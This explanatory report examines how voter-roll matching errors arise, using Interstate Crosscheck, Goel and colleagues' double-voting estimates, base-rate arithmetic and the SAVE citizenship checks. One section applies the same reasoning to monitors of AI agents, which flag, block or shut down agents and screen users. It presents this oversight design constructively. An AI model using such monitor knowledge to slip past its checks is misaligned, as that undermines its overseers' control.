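# Lessons from voter-roll matching errors for automated monitors that trigger consequential actions

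## How an automated match becomes a cancelled registration

In list maintenance, election officials look through voter rolls for people who have died, moved or become ineligible, and remove or correct their registrations. Every US state except North Dakota requires people to register before they vote in a federal election, so a missing registration can keep an eligible person from voting. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), based on a national survey of election offices, reports 211.1 million active voters in November 2024. In roughly the two years before that election, officials removed about 21.3 million voters from the rolls and sent 38.8 million confirmation notices to check whether voters' registered addresses were still correct.

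Much voter-roll maintenance starts with software comparing two lists. A match is a pair of records that the software classifies, using a rule, as belonging to the same person. The match is false if the records belong to different people. Several decisions, some made by software and some by people, come between a match and a cancellation, and an error can occur at any of them.

### Why the rolls need repair, and who repairs them

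Voter rolls become outdated because election offices rarely learn right away that a voter's circumstances have changed. If a voter moves from Ohio to Georgia and registers there, the Ohio registration stays on the rolls until Ohio officials learn of the move. Removing such records gives officials a more accurate count, which helps them decide how many ballots to print and how many polling places to open, and may help them spot double voting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Voter Registration Records and List Maintenance for Federal Elections* (2026). Critics object that some removal practices can break the law or keep eligible voters from voting.

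Matching is much harder because voter records carry no single national number. Federal law requires applicants to give a driver's licence number or, if they have no licence, the last four digits of a Social Security number, and the state assigns its own number to anyone with neither. One person's records in two states may therefore carry different identifiers. The public versions of the files contain even less, since many states withhold Social Security numbers, licence numbers and full birth dates. When Virginia asked North Carolina to exchange voter data, North Carolina declined and pointed to its public list. That list has neither a full year of birth nor a Social Security number, so it was no use for the comparison, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Annual List Maintenance Report* (2024).

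When records lack a shared identifying number, software has to match them by names and dates. Two records of the same person can look very different, and two people can share a name and birth date. Computer scientists call this the record linkage problem, and *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems* (Fábrega, Cable et al., 2025) lists it as one reason accurate rolls are hard to keep.

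Federal law requires each state to keep a single computerised voter list. It allows states to remove a voter only at the voter's request or because of death, a move out of the jurisdiction or, where state law provides for it, a disqualifying conviction or mental incapacity. Failing to vote is not a ground on its own. States choose their own methods within those limits, and local officials often make the final decision. In Virginia, the state elections department runs the matches, and registrars in 133 counties and cities approve or reject them.

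States also pool data, most famously through a non-profit called the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC). Members send ERIC their voter and motor-vehicle records at least every 60 days and get back lists of apparent movers, duplicates and deaths. For the first seven months of 2026, ERIC counts about 604,000 voters who apparently moved from one member state to another, 881,000 who apparently moved within a state, and 61,000 duplicate registrations within a state.

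Death records are the commonest outside source, but four other kinds of check raise harder questions of identity and status:

- Duplicate checks across states pair up registrations that seem to belong to one person, as nearly 30 states once did through a programme called Interstate Crosscheck.
- Mover checks compare the roll with postal change-of-address requests, motor-vehicle records, other states' rolls or returned mail.
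- Felony checks compare it with lists of convictions, in states where a conviction takes away the vote.
- Noncitizen checks compare it with motor-vehicle or federal records, the latter through SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a Department of Homeland Security lookup tool that has accepted bulk uploads of voters since its expansion in 2025.

### Six steps from data to harm

The Virginia Department of Elections' *Annual List Maintenance Report* (2025) describes a standard process of five steps. The department receives a list, compares it with the roll, and tells local registrars about potential matches. The registrars approve or reject each match, and the voter then gets notice of the cancellation. The account ends there, but a voter whose registration was cancelled by mistake may still need to get it corrected. Dividing the process into source data, matching rule, flag,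 review, action, and correction includes that last stage and also fits other states.

Ruth Alvarez, an invented voter, was born on 14 March 1979. She rents an apartment in a large building and votes occasionally. In 2021 a different Ruth Alvarez, with the same birth date, registers in a neighbouring state. The source data for both registrations are accurate.

In 2022 the two states exchange lists. Ruth's state treats two records as one person when first name, last name and date of birth agree. All three agree, so the rule produces a false match. Virginia's rule for comparing its roll with a partner state's would probably have prevented this, because it generally also requires a full Social Security number or its last four digits. Strict rules can miss real duplicates, though. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Best Practices* guide notes that this happens when a name has changed,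 a clerk has mistyped something, or the records share too few fields.

Because the other registration is newer, the software flags Ruth as someone who has moved away. A flag is the monitor's output marking a record as suspect. The match implies that two records belong to one person, and the flag adds that this person no longer lives in Ruth's apartment. The second claim can be false even when the first is true. *Measuring Mistakes*, Sweeney and Visnaw's study of removals in Ohio, describes college students who must register their cars in the state where they study but properly keep their voter registration at home. The study also mentions records that wrongly suggested a move because of a unit number, a variant spelling or an abbreviation in the address.

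A county clerk now reviews the flag. The clerk has the same two records that the software compared, sees that they agree, and approves.

This kind of review can also miss errors in the source data, as Virginia learned in 2023. The state police had been sending the elections department monthly lists of new felony convictions, and the lists wrongly included people who had violated probation on an older conviction. Local registrars removed those voters and mailed them cancellation letters. Checking names and birth dates would not have exposed the mistake, because the lists identified the right people. It was discovered only after someone reported a discrepancy in one person's record. By then the process had gone unchanged for decades, and a search of past cancellations found nearly 3,400 voters to reinstate.

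The state first mails Ruth a confirmation notice, but the address omits her apartment number and the notice ends up in the wrong mailbox. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2025) credits such notices with helping to prevent mistaken removals, but they can do so only if the voter reads them. After 30 days without a reply, the state marks her inactive. She doesn't vote in November 2022, or in November 2024, when she is away nursing her father. In January 2025 the state cancels her registration, which federal law permits because she neither answered the notice nor voted in either election.

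Voters often don't reply to confirmation notices. In the year to August 2025, Virginia sent about 191,000 notices and marked 152,137 voters inactive. In January 2025, it cancelled 221,072 registrations that had stayed inactive through two federal general elections. Most of those people may well have moved, but an unanswered notice does not distinguish those who did from Ruth.

Other flags lead to faster action. ERIC's members must at least contact a voter who appears to have moved before changing the record, but they may remove a voter listed as dead without writing first. In Virginia, a voter marked as a noncitizen in motor-vehicle data has 14 days to affirm citizenship before the registrar cancels the registration.

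Correction is the last step, and Ruth reaches it in November 2026, when a poll worker cannot find her name. Demos' *How States Can Protect Voters While Keeping Their Voter Rolls* warns that voters often discover wrongful removals only on Election Day or after the registration deadline. Ruth's options depend on where she lives. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Election Administration and Voting Survey (EAVS)* (2025), just over half of states allowed people to register and vote on the same day in 2024, and all but four offered provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they decide whether the voter is eligible. If a provisional ballot is her only option, she may leave without knowing whether her vote will count.

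Errors can also be corrected before registrations are cancelled. In 2019 Ohio published the names of 235,000 voters it planned to remove. An outside analyst reported errors in the list, and, as Sweeney and Visnaw recount, officials then acknowledged that about 20 percent of the names should not have been on it. In Ruth's case the error was not corrected in time, although everyone who handled her record followed the procedure.

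### Counting the errors

Discussions of a monitor's accuracy quickly go wrong unless the terms are defined. Suppose a mover check screens 1,000 records, 50 of which belong to voters who have actually moved away.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Voter has moved away | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Voter has not moved away | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a flagged case that does not have the problem, like the 38 voters who were flagged but had not moved. A false negative is a case that has the problem but is not flagged, and there are ten of these. The base rate is the share of all screened cases that have the problem, here 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent.

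The detection rate is the share of cases with the problem that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of problem-free cases that it flags, here 38 of 950, or 4 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the problem, here 40 of 78, or about 51 percent.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. This check wrongly flagged 38 of 950 settled voters, so its vendor could truthfully advertise that it leaves 96 percent of them alone. But those 38 mistakes were among only 78 flags, so a clerk working through the list could also truthfully complain that nearly half the names on it are wrong.

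An election office also never sees the completed table. It knows that it has 78 flags, but it can find out which are wrong only by checking them, and it has no sign of the ten movers it missed.

A false positive is also different from a false match. Ruth's case was both, but the Virginia voters on probation were false positives whose records the software had matched correctly. A false match can also produce a correct flag by accident, as it would have if Ruth had quietly moved to a third state. A stricter matching rule would have protected Ruth but not the 3,400 Virginians, who needed a better list from the police.

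### The same steps in other monitors

The same six steps can apply to monitoring an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The source data are the logs of what the agent did. In place of a matching rule, a classifier or a second model compares each of the agent's actions with a description of forbidden conduct and flags any that score above a threshold. An engineer may review the flag. The resulting action might be to block the command or shut the agent down. The correction is to let the work resume, which requires someone to notice the mistake.

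A company that screens users of its AI system flags people based on their conversations and account details. It may then ban them or report them to the police. An appeal can restore a banned account, but it does much less for someone whose name the police already have.

Ruth had two and a half years between the notice and the cancellation, but a monitor meant to stop a destructive command has to act before the command runs, so the review may come after the block. The review can also be harder. One phone call could have settled whether Ruth had moved, but an engineer may not be able to tell from the log alone whether an agent's strange command was an attack, a mistake or a sensible shortcut.

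Anomaly-based monitors flag behaviour because it departs from what is normal or expected, without direct proof of wrongdoing. Election offices do this on a small scale. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission recommends reviewing the records of voters listed as over one hundred years old. Some of them are younger, because many offices entered a placeholder such as 1 January 1900 when they had no birth date on file. The Commission suggests contacting listed centenarians who have not voted in the last several elections to confirm their details.

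Readers who break a monitor into parts in this way, and put rough numbers on them, can judge what its flags prove and how many are likely to be wrong. They can then decide what a flag justifies before anyone has checked it, who should check it, and which errors to count afterwards.

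## Decide what a flag proves: the Interstate Crosscheck case

Ruth Alvarez lost her registration because her state treated a shared name and birth date as proof that two records belonged to one person. Interstate Crosscheck, which nearly 30 states once used to look for duplicates, applied the same rule to tens of millions of records a year. Researchers later obtained some of its matches, along with information about Social Security numbers that makes it possible to check how reliable the flags were. Their reliability depended heavily on what an official wanted to conclude from them.

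### How Crosscheck worked

Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska agreed in December 2005 to compare their voter rolls. Kris Kobach, later the Kansas secretary of state, became the programme's best-known advocate. In *Presentation by Kansas Secretary of State Kris W. Kobach*, Kobach (2013) said the programme was meant to find duplicate registrations and people who may have voted twice. According to Project Vote (2010), it merged with a second group of states in 2010. By 2013 it was comparing 84.9 million records from 22 states.

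Each state extracted its roll on 15 January and uploaded it to a server in Arkansas. Kansas staff ran the comparison, posted the results in early February and deleted the other states' data. Each state then handled its results under its own law. When a voter seemed to have moved away, many states mailed a confirmation notice if theirs was the older registration.

The uploaded files held middle names, suffixes such as "Jr.", the last four digits of Social Security numbers, addresses, registration dates and voting history, but the software matched two records if just the first name, last name and date of birth agreed. Advancement Project's *Questions & Answers* (2015) explains that the reports listed the middle name, suffix and four digits, but the software did not use them for matching. Kobach's slides illustrated a potential match with John Public of Colorado and John Q. Public of Kansas,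 who had the same four digits but would have matched even if the digits had differed.

A broad first pass like this can be sensible if someone then compares the remaining fields. The programme's own guide warned that "a significant number of apparent double votes are false positives", and mentioned poll-book mistakes and fathers and sons with the same name. But in 2013 the Virginia State Board of Elections wrote to local officials that the matches were "extremely accurate" and that the Social Security digits agreed in every one, which was false. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2017), a draft of a study published three years later, quotes the letter. In Ada County, Idaho, officials removed more than 750 voters based on name and birth-date matches and then had to reinstate them.

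Crosscheck stopped running in 2017 amid concerns about data security. Lowe (2019), in *Kansas Voter Tracking System Championed By Former SOS Kris Kobach Is ‘Dead’*, reported the legal settlement that effectively ended it. States still have to choose matching rules. Manion and Kimball (2026), in *The Challenges of Voter List Maintenance After a State Leaves ERIC*, discuss the data-sharing agreements available to states that leave ERIC, the consortium many states had preferred to Crosscheck.

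### Why strangers match

Two voters picked at random almost never share a full name and a birth date. But a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a national comparison involves an enormous number of them.

Suppose 200 voters have the same name and year of birth. They form 19,900 pairs. If birthdays fall evenly over the year, each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday, so we should expect 19,900/365, or about 55, matching pairs even if nobody has registered twice. Doubling the group to 400 voters roughly quadruples the expected number of coincidental matches, to about 219.

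Crosscheck followed a similar pattern. Between 2012 and 2013, its records increased by 88 percent, while its potential matches rose from about 1.4 million to 5.0 million. (Both match totals count each pair twice, once for each state.) Coincidence explains only part of the increase, because adding states also adds real duplicates.

The figure of 55 is also too low for most names, because birthdays do not fall evenly. If *p* is the share of namesakes born on a given day, the chance that two of them were both born on that day is *p*², and the chance that they share a birthday is the sum of *p*² over all the days of the year. This sum is smallest, at 1/365, when every day is equally common, and any clustering makes it larger.

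Birthdays among people with the same name are not spread evenly over the year. Voters named June tend to have June birthdays, and an unusual number of Josefinas were born on 19 March, their name day. Babies of every name are also born more often on weekdays than at weekends. If a quarter of the 200 namesakes had June birthdays and the rest were spread evenly over the other months, the expected number of coincidences would rise from 55 to about 75. An analyst who assumed even birthdays would mistake about 20 pairs of different people for duplicates.

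Year-to-year changes in a name's popularity matter even more. Among 200 people with the same name whose birth years are spread evenly over 50 years, about one pair should share a full birth date. If the name was popular for only five years and all 200 were born in that period, there should be about 11 such pairs.

Missing data makes false matches more likely. In *Pence’s voter fraud commission will almost certainly ‘find’ thousands of duplicate registrations*, Pettigrew and Komisarchik (2017) built a file of more than 150 million registered voters in which every combination of name and full birth date was unique, so it contained no duplicates under Crosscheck's rule. After they deleted the day of birth, a randomly chosen voter had a 13.6 percent chance of matching at least one other person. With only the year of birth left, the chance was 36.2 percent.

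### Counting double votes without naming a double voter

These coincidences can be subtracted, at least in aggregate. Goel, Meredith and colleagues did this in *One Person, One Vote* (2020) to estimate how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. They started with a commercial file of 126.4 million vote records, meaning registrations that election offices had marked as used to vote. First name, last name and date of birth were the only identifying details in the file that were consistently available across all states.

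The researchers first had to remove records with doubtful birth dates. About 14 percent of the records showed a birthday on the first of a month, although those 12 days should account for only about 3 percent. Many of these dates were presumably placeholders, like the 1 January 1900 entries that make some voters look over a hundred years old, so the team dropped all records with first-of-month birthdays. It also dropped seven states where many pairs of records with the same name and birth date also had the same address, probably because clerks had given fathers and sons the same birth date. This left 104.2 million records, with 763,133 pairs that matched on name and birth date.

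With the seven states still in the sample, dropping the first-of-the-month birthdays cut the estimated number of double votes from about 410,000 to about 40,000. Dropping those states as well cut it to about 21,700.

For each combination of first name, last name and birth year, the method compares the pairs in the file with the number that chance should produce:

estimated double votes = (*m* − *S* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2) / (1 − *S*)

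Here *n* is the number of vote records, *m* is the number of pairs with the same birthday, and *S* is the chance that two different people with that name and birth year share a birthday. The subtraction treats every pair as a possible coincidence, including the real double votes, and dividing by 1 − *S* corrects the small error this causes. If the 200 namesakes with evenly spread birthdays produced 60 matching pairs, the estimate would be about 5.5 double votes.

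Goel and colleagues estimated *S* from how common each weekday and calendar date was among voters' birthdays, and from the seasonal pattern of each first name. There is too little data on rare names to estimate a separate pattern for each, so the model pulls their estimates towards the average for all names. The team tested the whole procedure on 100 artificial voter files containing a known number of added double votes, and the estimates were close to the true values.

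The results for the real file added up to 21,724 double votes, with a standard error of 1,728, or about one in 35 of the matching pairs. In the other 97 percent, two different people had each cast one vote.

The researchers' sample held about 81 percent of the 129 million votes cast, so they had to scale up their count to cover the whole country. A double vote shows up only if both of its records are in the sample, and the chance of that is about 0.81 squared, or 65 percent. Adjusting for this gave an estimate of 33,346 double votes, or about one for every 4,000 voters.

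Even this estimate is probably too high. It assumes that election offices correctly recorded who voted, and Goel and colleagues calculate that a clerical error rate of 1.3 percent would explain nearly all of the apparent double votes. Their audit of poll books in Philadelphia suggests that such errors are common enough to affect the estimate.

An earlier study shows how much estimates of double voting depend on how chance matches are modeled. Michael McDonald and Justin Levitt found 884 matching pairs of vote records in New Jersey's 2004 election and estimated that 300 to 500 people had voted twice. Like Goel and colleagues, they subtracted chance matches, but they drew birth years from the ages of all voters and assumed that birthdays fell evenly within each year. When Goel and colleagues applied that method to their 2012 sample, it produced about 200,000 double votes, roughly ten times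 the estimate from their own method. Most of the gap arose because names go in and out of fashion, which makes people with the same name more likely to share a birth year. McDonald and Levitt had warned that patterns in names and birth dates could inflate their figure.

The subtraction cannot identify any of the estimated 21,724 double voters. A typical matching pair has less than a 5 percent chance of being the same person, and the three fields do not distinguish the real cases from the coincidences. A legislature can use such an estimate to judge the size of a problem, but it gives a prosecutor no reason to pick one pair over another.

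### Three questions about one flag

Goel and colleagues asked every state that took part in Crosscheck in 2012 for its matches so that they could judge individual pairs, but only Iowa could supply its list in a usable form. Iowa's list for that year had 100,140 pairs. The state withheld the Social Security digits but indicated whether each record had them and whether the digits in each pair matched.

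Two strangers with the same name and birth date have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of also sharing the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. Records with matching digits therefore almost certainly belong to one person, while those with different digits belong to two people unless someone made a typing error. The digits were known for both records in 34,900 of the 2012 pairs and 48,955 of the 2014 pairs. The researchers then looked up which registrations people had used to vote in that year's election.

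| Registrations used to vote | 2012, digits agree | 2012, digits differ | 2014, digits agree | 2014, digits differ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 | 9 | 2,809 |
| Only the earlier one | 2,542 | 1,678 | 2,018 | 3,418 |
| Only the later one, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 | 8,613 | 2,709 |
| Neither one | 14,008 | 3,178 | 23,549 | 5,830 |
| Total | 25,987 | 8,913 | 34,189 | 14,766 |

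An election official might use a Crosscheck flag to answer three separate questions, and the quality of the answer varies enormously.

The two records in a flagged pair usually belong to the same person. In 2012 the digits agreed in 25,987 of 34,900 pairs, or about 74 percent, and in 2014 the share was about 70 percent. Because about a quarter of flags are wrong, a flag justifies looking further but not cancelling a registration without a check.

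As far as these records show, people registered in two states have almost never done anything wrong. People often register in a new state without cancelling their old registration. Kobach himself said that nearly all double registrations are unintentional and come from people moving, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Program run by Kobach checks voter registration records*. Of the 34,900 pairs in 2012, only seven, or about one in 5,000, involved one person with a vote recorded in both states.

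Looking only at pairs in which both registrations had been used, as an investigator might do to improve those odds, makes the identity question much harder. In 2012, the digits differed in all but seven of the 1,483 such pairs. Two strangers who share a name and birth date will often both vote, while one person with two registrations nearly always votes once, so the two votes that make a pair look most suspicious also make it more likely to be two people. Goel and colleagues' model had predicted that about one in 150 of these pairs would be a double vote. The observed figure was about one in 200, which is good evidence that the model works.

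Even a correct match with two recorded votes can have an innocent explanation. Charles Jeter Jr., a North Carolina legislator, appeared to have voted in both Carolinas in 2004 because a poll manager's mistake led his mother to sign beside his old registration when she voted in South Carolina. Joe Moschella, a retired transit worker, did vote twice in 2000, but the records would have confirmed only his identity, not whether he meant to cheat. According to Slate (2004), he went to the polls on Staten Island because he thought he had mailed his absentee ballot to Florida too late.

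In his 2013 slides, Kobach cited referrals to prosecutors as evidence of success, listing 14 suspected double votes involving Kansas from the 2008 and 2010 elections. The cases may have been worthwhile, but investigators had to build them from signatures and other records after the match.

When registrations in two states matched, Crosscheck's guide recommended cancelling the one with the earlier registration date if the Social Security digits agreed and the middle names were consistent. Indiana wrote a similar rule into law, though it required only the name and birth date to match. People usually register again after they move, but the registration with the earlier date isn't always the outdated one. Some states record the date when a voter first registered, while others record the date of the latest change. A voter might also register in Iowa in 2012, vote in Illinois in 2014 and return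 to Iowa in 2016, where the office revives the old registration with its old date, so the earlier registration is the current one.

In 11,972 of the Iowa pairs from 2012, both registrations belonged to the same person, who voted with only one of them. In 2,542 of these pairs, or 21 percent, that was the earlier registration. Cancelling the earlier registration in every pair would have cancelled the ones those 2,542 people voted with and prevented seven double votes, which is about 363 voters affected for each double vote prevented. In 2014, it would have affected 2,018 voters and prevented nine double votes, or about 224 voters for each.

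Those figures apply if officials act only when the digits match. If they had cancelled the earlier registration in all 34,900 pairs, they would also have cancelled 3,154 registrations that belonged to someone else and had been used to vote that year. In total, they would have cancelled 5,696 used registrations for the same seven double votes, or about 814 for each double vote.

These ratios warrant some caution because about 65 percent of Iowa's pairs lacked digits on at least one side, and double voting may be more common among them. States in Crosscheck may also have discouraged double voting more than others did. Goel and colleagues point out that even if there were five to ten times as many double votes, the rule would still affect many more legitimate voters than double voters. They call the affected votes "impeded" rather than lost, because some people would notice the cancellation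 and fix it in time.

A monitor's precision depends on what its flag is supposed to prove. In the 2012 Iowa sample, Crosscheck's precision was about 74 percent for the claim that a person had two registrations, but about 0.02 percent for the claim that a person voted twice. Anyone who plans to act on a flag should therefore write down the exact claim the action requires and measure the precision for that claim.

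### Where "99 percent wrong" came from

Press coverage of Crosscheck often confused these questions in the other direction. Election Law Blog's *This anti-voter fraud program gets it wrong over 99 percent* reproduces a news story whose headline makes that claim. Pettigrew and Komisarchik wrote that at least 199 of every 200 flagged registrations were false matches. The Nation's *The Crosscheck Voter Database Is a Security Threat* turned the finding into a claim that Crosscheck made a legitimate voter "99 percent more likely" to be purged than an illegitimate one.

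All three seem to go back to the 2017 draft, in which Goel and colleagues reported that Crosscheck's purging strategy would eliminate about 200 registrations used for legitimate votes for each one used for a double vote. They based this figure only on the Iowa pairs with matching digits and consistent middle names, and left out states with many doubtful birth dates. In 2012, voters used only the earlier registration in 585 of these pairs and both registrations in three, a ratio of 195 to 1. In 2014, the numbers were 660 and three, or 220 to 1.

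As far as the researchers could tell, all of those pairs were correct matches. The 200-to-1 ratio compares the two effects of cancelling a registration when the official already knows that both records belong to one person, so it cannot measure how often Crosscheck mistook two people for one.

The published paper raised the figure from 200 to more than 300 impeded votes for each double vote prevented in 2012. It relied on the digits without the middle names and used more of Iowa's list, which gave the 2,542 and seven in the table.

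Reporters in 2017 had some reason to think that most matches were false, because the draft said so. It classified 60 percent of the 2012 pairs as unlikely to be one person because their middle names or digits differed. The final paper concluded the opposite, that roughly three-quarters of the flagged pairs were real duplicates. Neither version supports a false-match rate of 99 percent for flags in general.

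The 99 percent figure is right for one claim. The Daily Beast's *Lawsuit* called the software "99% inaccurate" in its headline, but its summary said that more than 99 percent of the *voter fraud* Crosscheck identified was false. If "voter fraud" here means pairs in which both registrations had been used to vote, the Iowa figure is 99.5 percent.

### What four more digits add

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) sets out the standard statistical method for working out how much a matching field should count. Each field has a likelihood ratio, which is how often the field agrees when two records belong to the same person, divided by how often it agrees when they belong to different people. Once the field is found to match, the odds that the records belong to one person are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

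Software usually takes the logarithm of each ratio as a weight and adds the weights up. Agreement on a rare surname gets a larger weight than agreement on Smith. Disagreement on a field that rarely changes, such as date of birth, gets a negative weight. Pairs whose total is above an upper cut-off count as matches, pairs below a lower one count as non-matches, and a person examines those in between. Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, which is not quite true of first names and birthdays, because people named June are more likely to have been born in June.

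The starting odds matter as much as the weights. In 2013 Crosscheck compared 2.1 million records from Iowa with 1.8 million from Kansas, which makes about 3.7 trillion pairs. Kobach's slides list 4,318 matches between the two states. If three-quarters of them were real duplicates, as in Iowa's list for 2012, then the odds that a random pair belonged to one person were about 1 to 1.1 billion. Agreement on name and birth date multiplied those odds by more than three billion, which raised them to only about 3 to 1.

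If two records belong to the same person, the last four digits of their Social Security numbers should nearly always agree. If they belong to different people, the digits agree about once in 10,000 times. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 10,000, which raises odds of 3 to 1 to about 30,000 to 1.

A match on the same digits leaves more doubt when votes were cast under both registrations. In Iowa in 2012, the odds that such a pair belonged to one person were 7 to 1,476, or about 1 to 211, before comparing the digits. A match multiplies those odds by 10,000, to about 47 to 1. This is still strong evidence, but about one such match in 48 would be a coincidence, compared with one in 30,000 for an ordinary flagged pair.

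Mismatched digits are also evidence. If clerks mistype the digits in 1 percent of real duplicates, a mismatch divides the odds that a pair is one person by about 100. An ordinary pair then goes from 3 to 1 in favour of being one person to about 33 to 1 against. Crosscheck's reports often contained this information, but its matching rule did not use it.

Supporters of tougher action on double voting emphasize that Social Security numbers can help confirm matches between voter records. *New Report Exposes Thousands of Illegal Votes in 2016 Election* (von Spakovsky, 2017) cites a study by the Government Accountability Institute, a conservative research group. The institute obtained voter data from 21 states and hired companies with commercial databases to check names and birth dates against Social Security numbers. It found 8,471 votes in 2016 that it considered highly likely to be duplicates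 and extrapolated to about 45,000 nationwide. It said that matching on name, birth date and Social Security number gives "virtually zero false positives".

The argument is largely right about identity. A full Social Security number is even stronger evidence than its last four digits, if the commercial database has attached it to the right person. Crosscheck's critics wanted better identifiers too. Advancement Project, a civil rights group, preferred ERIC partly because it compared more fields, including the last four digits. The main practical limit is missing data. Von Spakovsky notes that over 30 percent of Rhode Island's registered voters had neither a Social Security number nor a driver's licence number on file.

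The advocates are wrong to treat the matches as proof of illegal votes. Even a perfect match shows only that one person has two registrations marked as used, and a clerk may have marked one of them by mistake. The two sides disagree about how many of the apparent double votes are real, though they roughly agree on the total. The institute extrapolated 45,000, and Goel and colleagues estimated 33,346 for 2012 using a completely different method.

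### Florida's wider net

Crosscheck required its three fields to match exactly, but an earlier comparison in Florida accepted names that were only similar. Before the 2000 election, the state hired a company called Database Technologies to compare its voter roll with records of felony convictions. *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election* (2001), a report by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, found that state officials had preferred broader criteria, knowing that these would bring in names that might not be matches, and had left county election supervisors to check them.

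A looser matching rule can find people with convictions whom an exact rule misses because they appear under nicknames or misspelled surnames, but it also matches more unrelated people. Since a typical roll holds far more people without a felony conviction than with one, even a slightly looser rule can add more wrong names than right ones. The likelihood ratio of each match falls, so reviewers have to find the evidence that the software no longer requires.

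The Commission found that at least 14 percent of the people on the list in Miami-Dade County did not belong there. Some had regained their voting rights, and a stricter name match would not have helped them, just as it would not have helped the Virginia voters on probation.

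## Estimate how many flags will be wrong: base rates and the citizenship checks

Goel and colleagues could measure Crosscheck's precision because Iowa had kept Social Security digits that the matching rule did not use. An election office about to adopt a new check rarely has comparable data, but it can still roughly forecast how many flags will be wrong from the base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

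The citizenship checks that many states began running in 2025 are very hard for any monitor to do accurately, because registered noncitizens are rare. Texas ran one of the first checks and then spent eleven months working out how many of the people it had flagged were citizens.

### Forecasting precision from three rates

Call the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*. Noncitizens make up a share *b* of the roll and the check flags a share *d* of them, so true flags amount to *d* × *b* of all voters. Citizens make up the remaining 1 − *b*, so false flags amount to *f* × (1 − *b*). Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags:

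precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose a state has 18 million registered voters, of whom 0.01 percent are noncitizens. Its citizenship check flags every noncitizen and wrongly flags 1 percent of citizens. That produces 1,800 correct flags and about 180,000 false ones, so the check's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 1 percent.

Better detection can't help, since the check already misses nobody. The only way to rescue it is to cut the false-positive rate, and the cut has to be enormous:

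| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 percent | 1,800 | 179,982 | 1% |
| 0.1 percent | 1,800 | 17,998 | 9% |
| 0.01 percent | 1,800 | 1,800 | 50% |
| 0.001 percent | 1,800 | 180 | 91% |

An official can quickly test a citizenship check by comparing its false-positive rate with the share of voters who are noncitizens. If the two are equal and the check catches every noncitizen, about half its flags will be right. If one voter in 10,000 is a noncitizen and the check wrongly flags one citizen in 1,000, most of its flags will be wrong.

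The base rate is uncertain and varies between states. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) describes an audit of more than 2 million voter records, reported by Utah in May 2026, that found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones, or about 0.0026 percent. The Washington Examiner's *Non-citizen voting is real* (2026), an opinion piece, says that New Jersey's governor acknowledged roughly 6,600 noncitizens on the rolls, which would be around 0.1 percent of the state's voters. The same check, with perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, would have a precision of about 21 percent in a state like Utah and 91 percent in a state like New Jersey.

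It is also hard to show in advance that a false-positive rate is low enough. If a check wrongly flags none of *n* known citizens, we can rule out only rates above about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. A flawless pilot on 10,000 citizens is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.03 percent. In the state with 18 million voters, that rate could produce 5,400 false flags alongside 1,800 true ones.

Even that calculation assumes the pilot group resembles the voters on the roll. A pilot of mostly US-born people would reveal little about SAVE, the Department of Homeland Security's lookup tool, because most of the tool's known errors involve people who became citizens later in life or were born abroad.

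### How SAVE looks up a voter

The federal government created SAVE in 1987 so that benefits agencies could check immigrants' eligibility. It queries other federal databases and has no master list of citizens. The American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) calls the results generally accurate but not foolproof, because those databases can be wrong or out of date.

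Until 2025 SAVE was of little use for checking whole voter rolls. Friedman and Orey, researchers at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, report that each query cost money, covered one person and required an immigration number, which election offices seldom have. They add that SAVE had no access to Social Security data, so it could not confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States.

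The overhaul removed all of these limits. States can now check thousands of voters at once, for free, using full Social Security numbers or just the last four digits. By October 2026, 101 election offices in 29 states had agreements to use SAVE for voter registration or list maintenance.

According to *What Is the SAVE System?* by the Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that opposes this use of the tool, SAVE first checks Social Security data. If the record has a "foreign born" indicator, SAVE then checks Homeland Security and State Department records. But it cannot search the Homeland Security files without an immigration number, which voter rolls usually don't include. The result may then depend on whatever the Social Security Administration last recorded.

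The citizenship entry in a naturalised citizen's Social Security record is often out of date. The Social Security Administration records a person's citizenship when it issues a number. Naturalisation happens years later at a different agency, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), and the Social Security record has traditionally changed only when the new citizen reported it. For example, a nurse might move from Manila to Houston in 2009, get a Social Security number as a permanent resident, naturalise in 2024 and register to vote that week. Unless she has reported the change, her Social Security record may still list her as a noncitizen, which was correct in 2009.

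Other citizens have similar gaps in their records. USCIS has said that common mistakes involve people who were born abroad as citizens but have no official record of citizenship, and people who became citizens automatically as children through a parent and never updated their files. Older Americans' citizenship may be missing for a different reason, since the Social Security Administration began recording it systematically only in the 1970s, according to Biometric Update's *USCIS expands program to verify voter citizenship using partial Social Security numbers*. A blank entry might leave a voter unconfirmed rather than marked as a noncitizen.

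These errors depend on a person's history, so they affect some groups much more than others. Suppose a state has 18 million voters, one in ten of them naturalised, and its check wrongly flags 600 citizens, all naturalised. The false-positive rate is about 1 in 30,000 for the whole roll, but 1 in 3,000 for naturalised voters and zero for everyone else. It would be higher still among recently naturalised voters. A rate measured in a state with few new citizens is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a state with many. In Missouri, more than 70 county election clerks complained that their lists included voters they had personally registered at naturalisation ceremonies.

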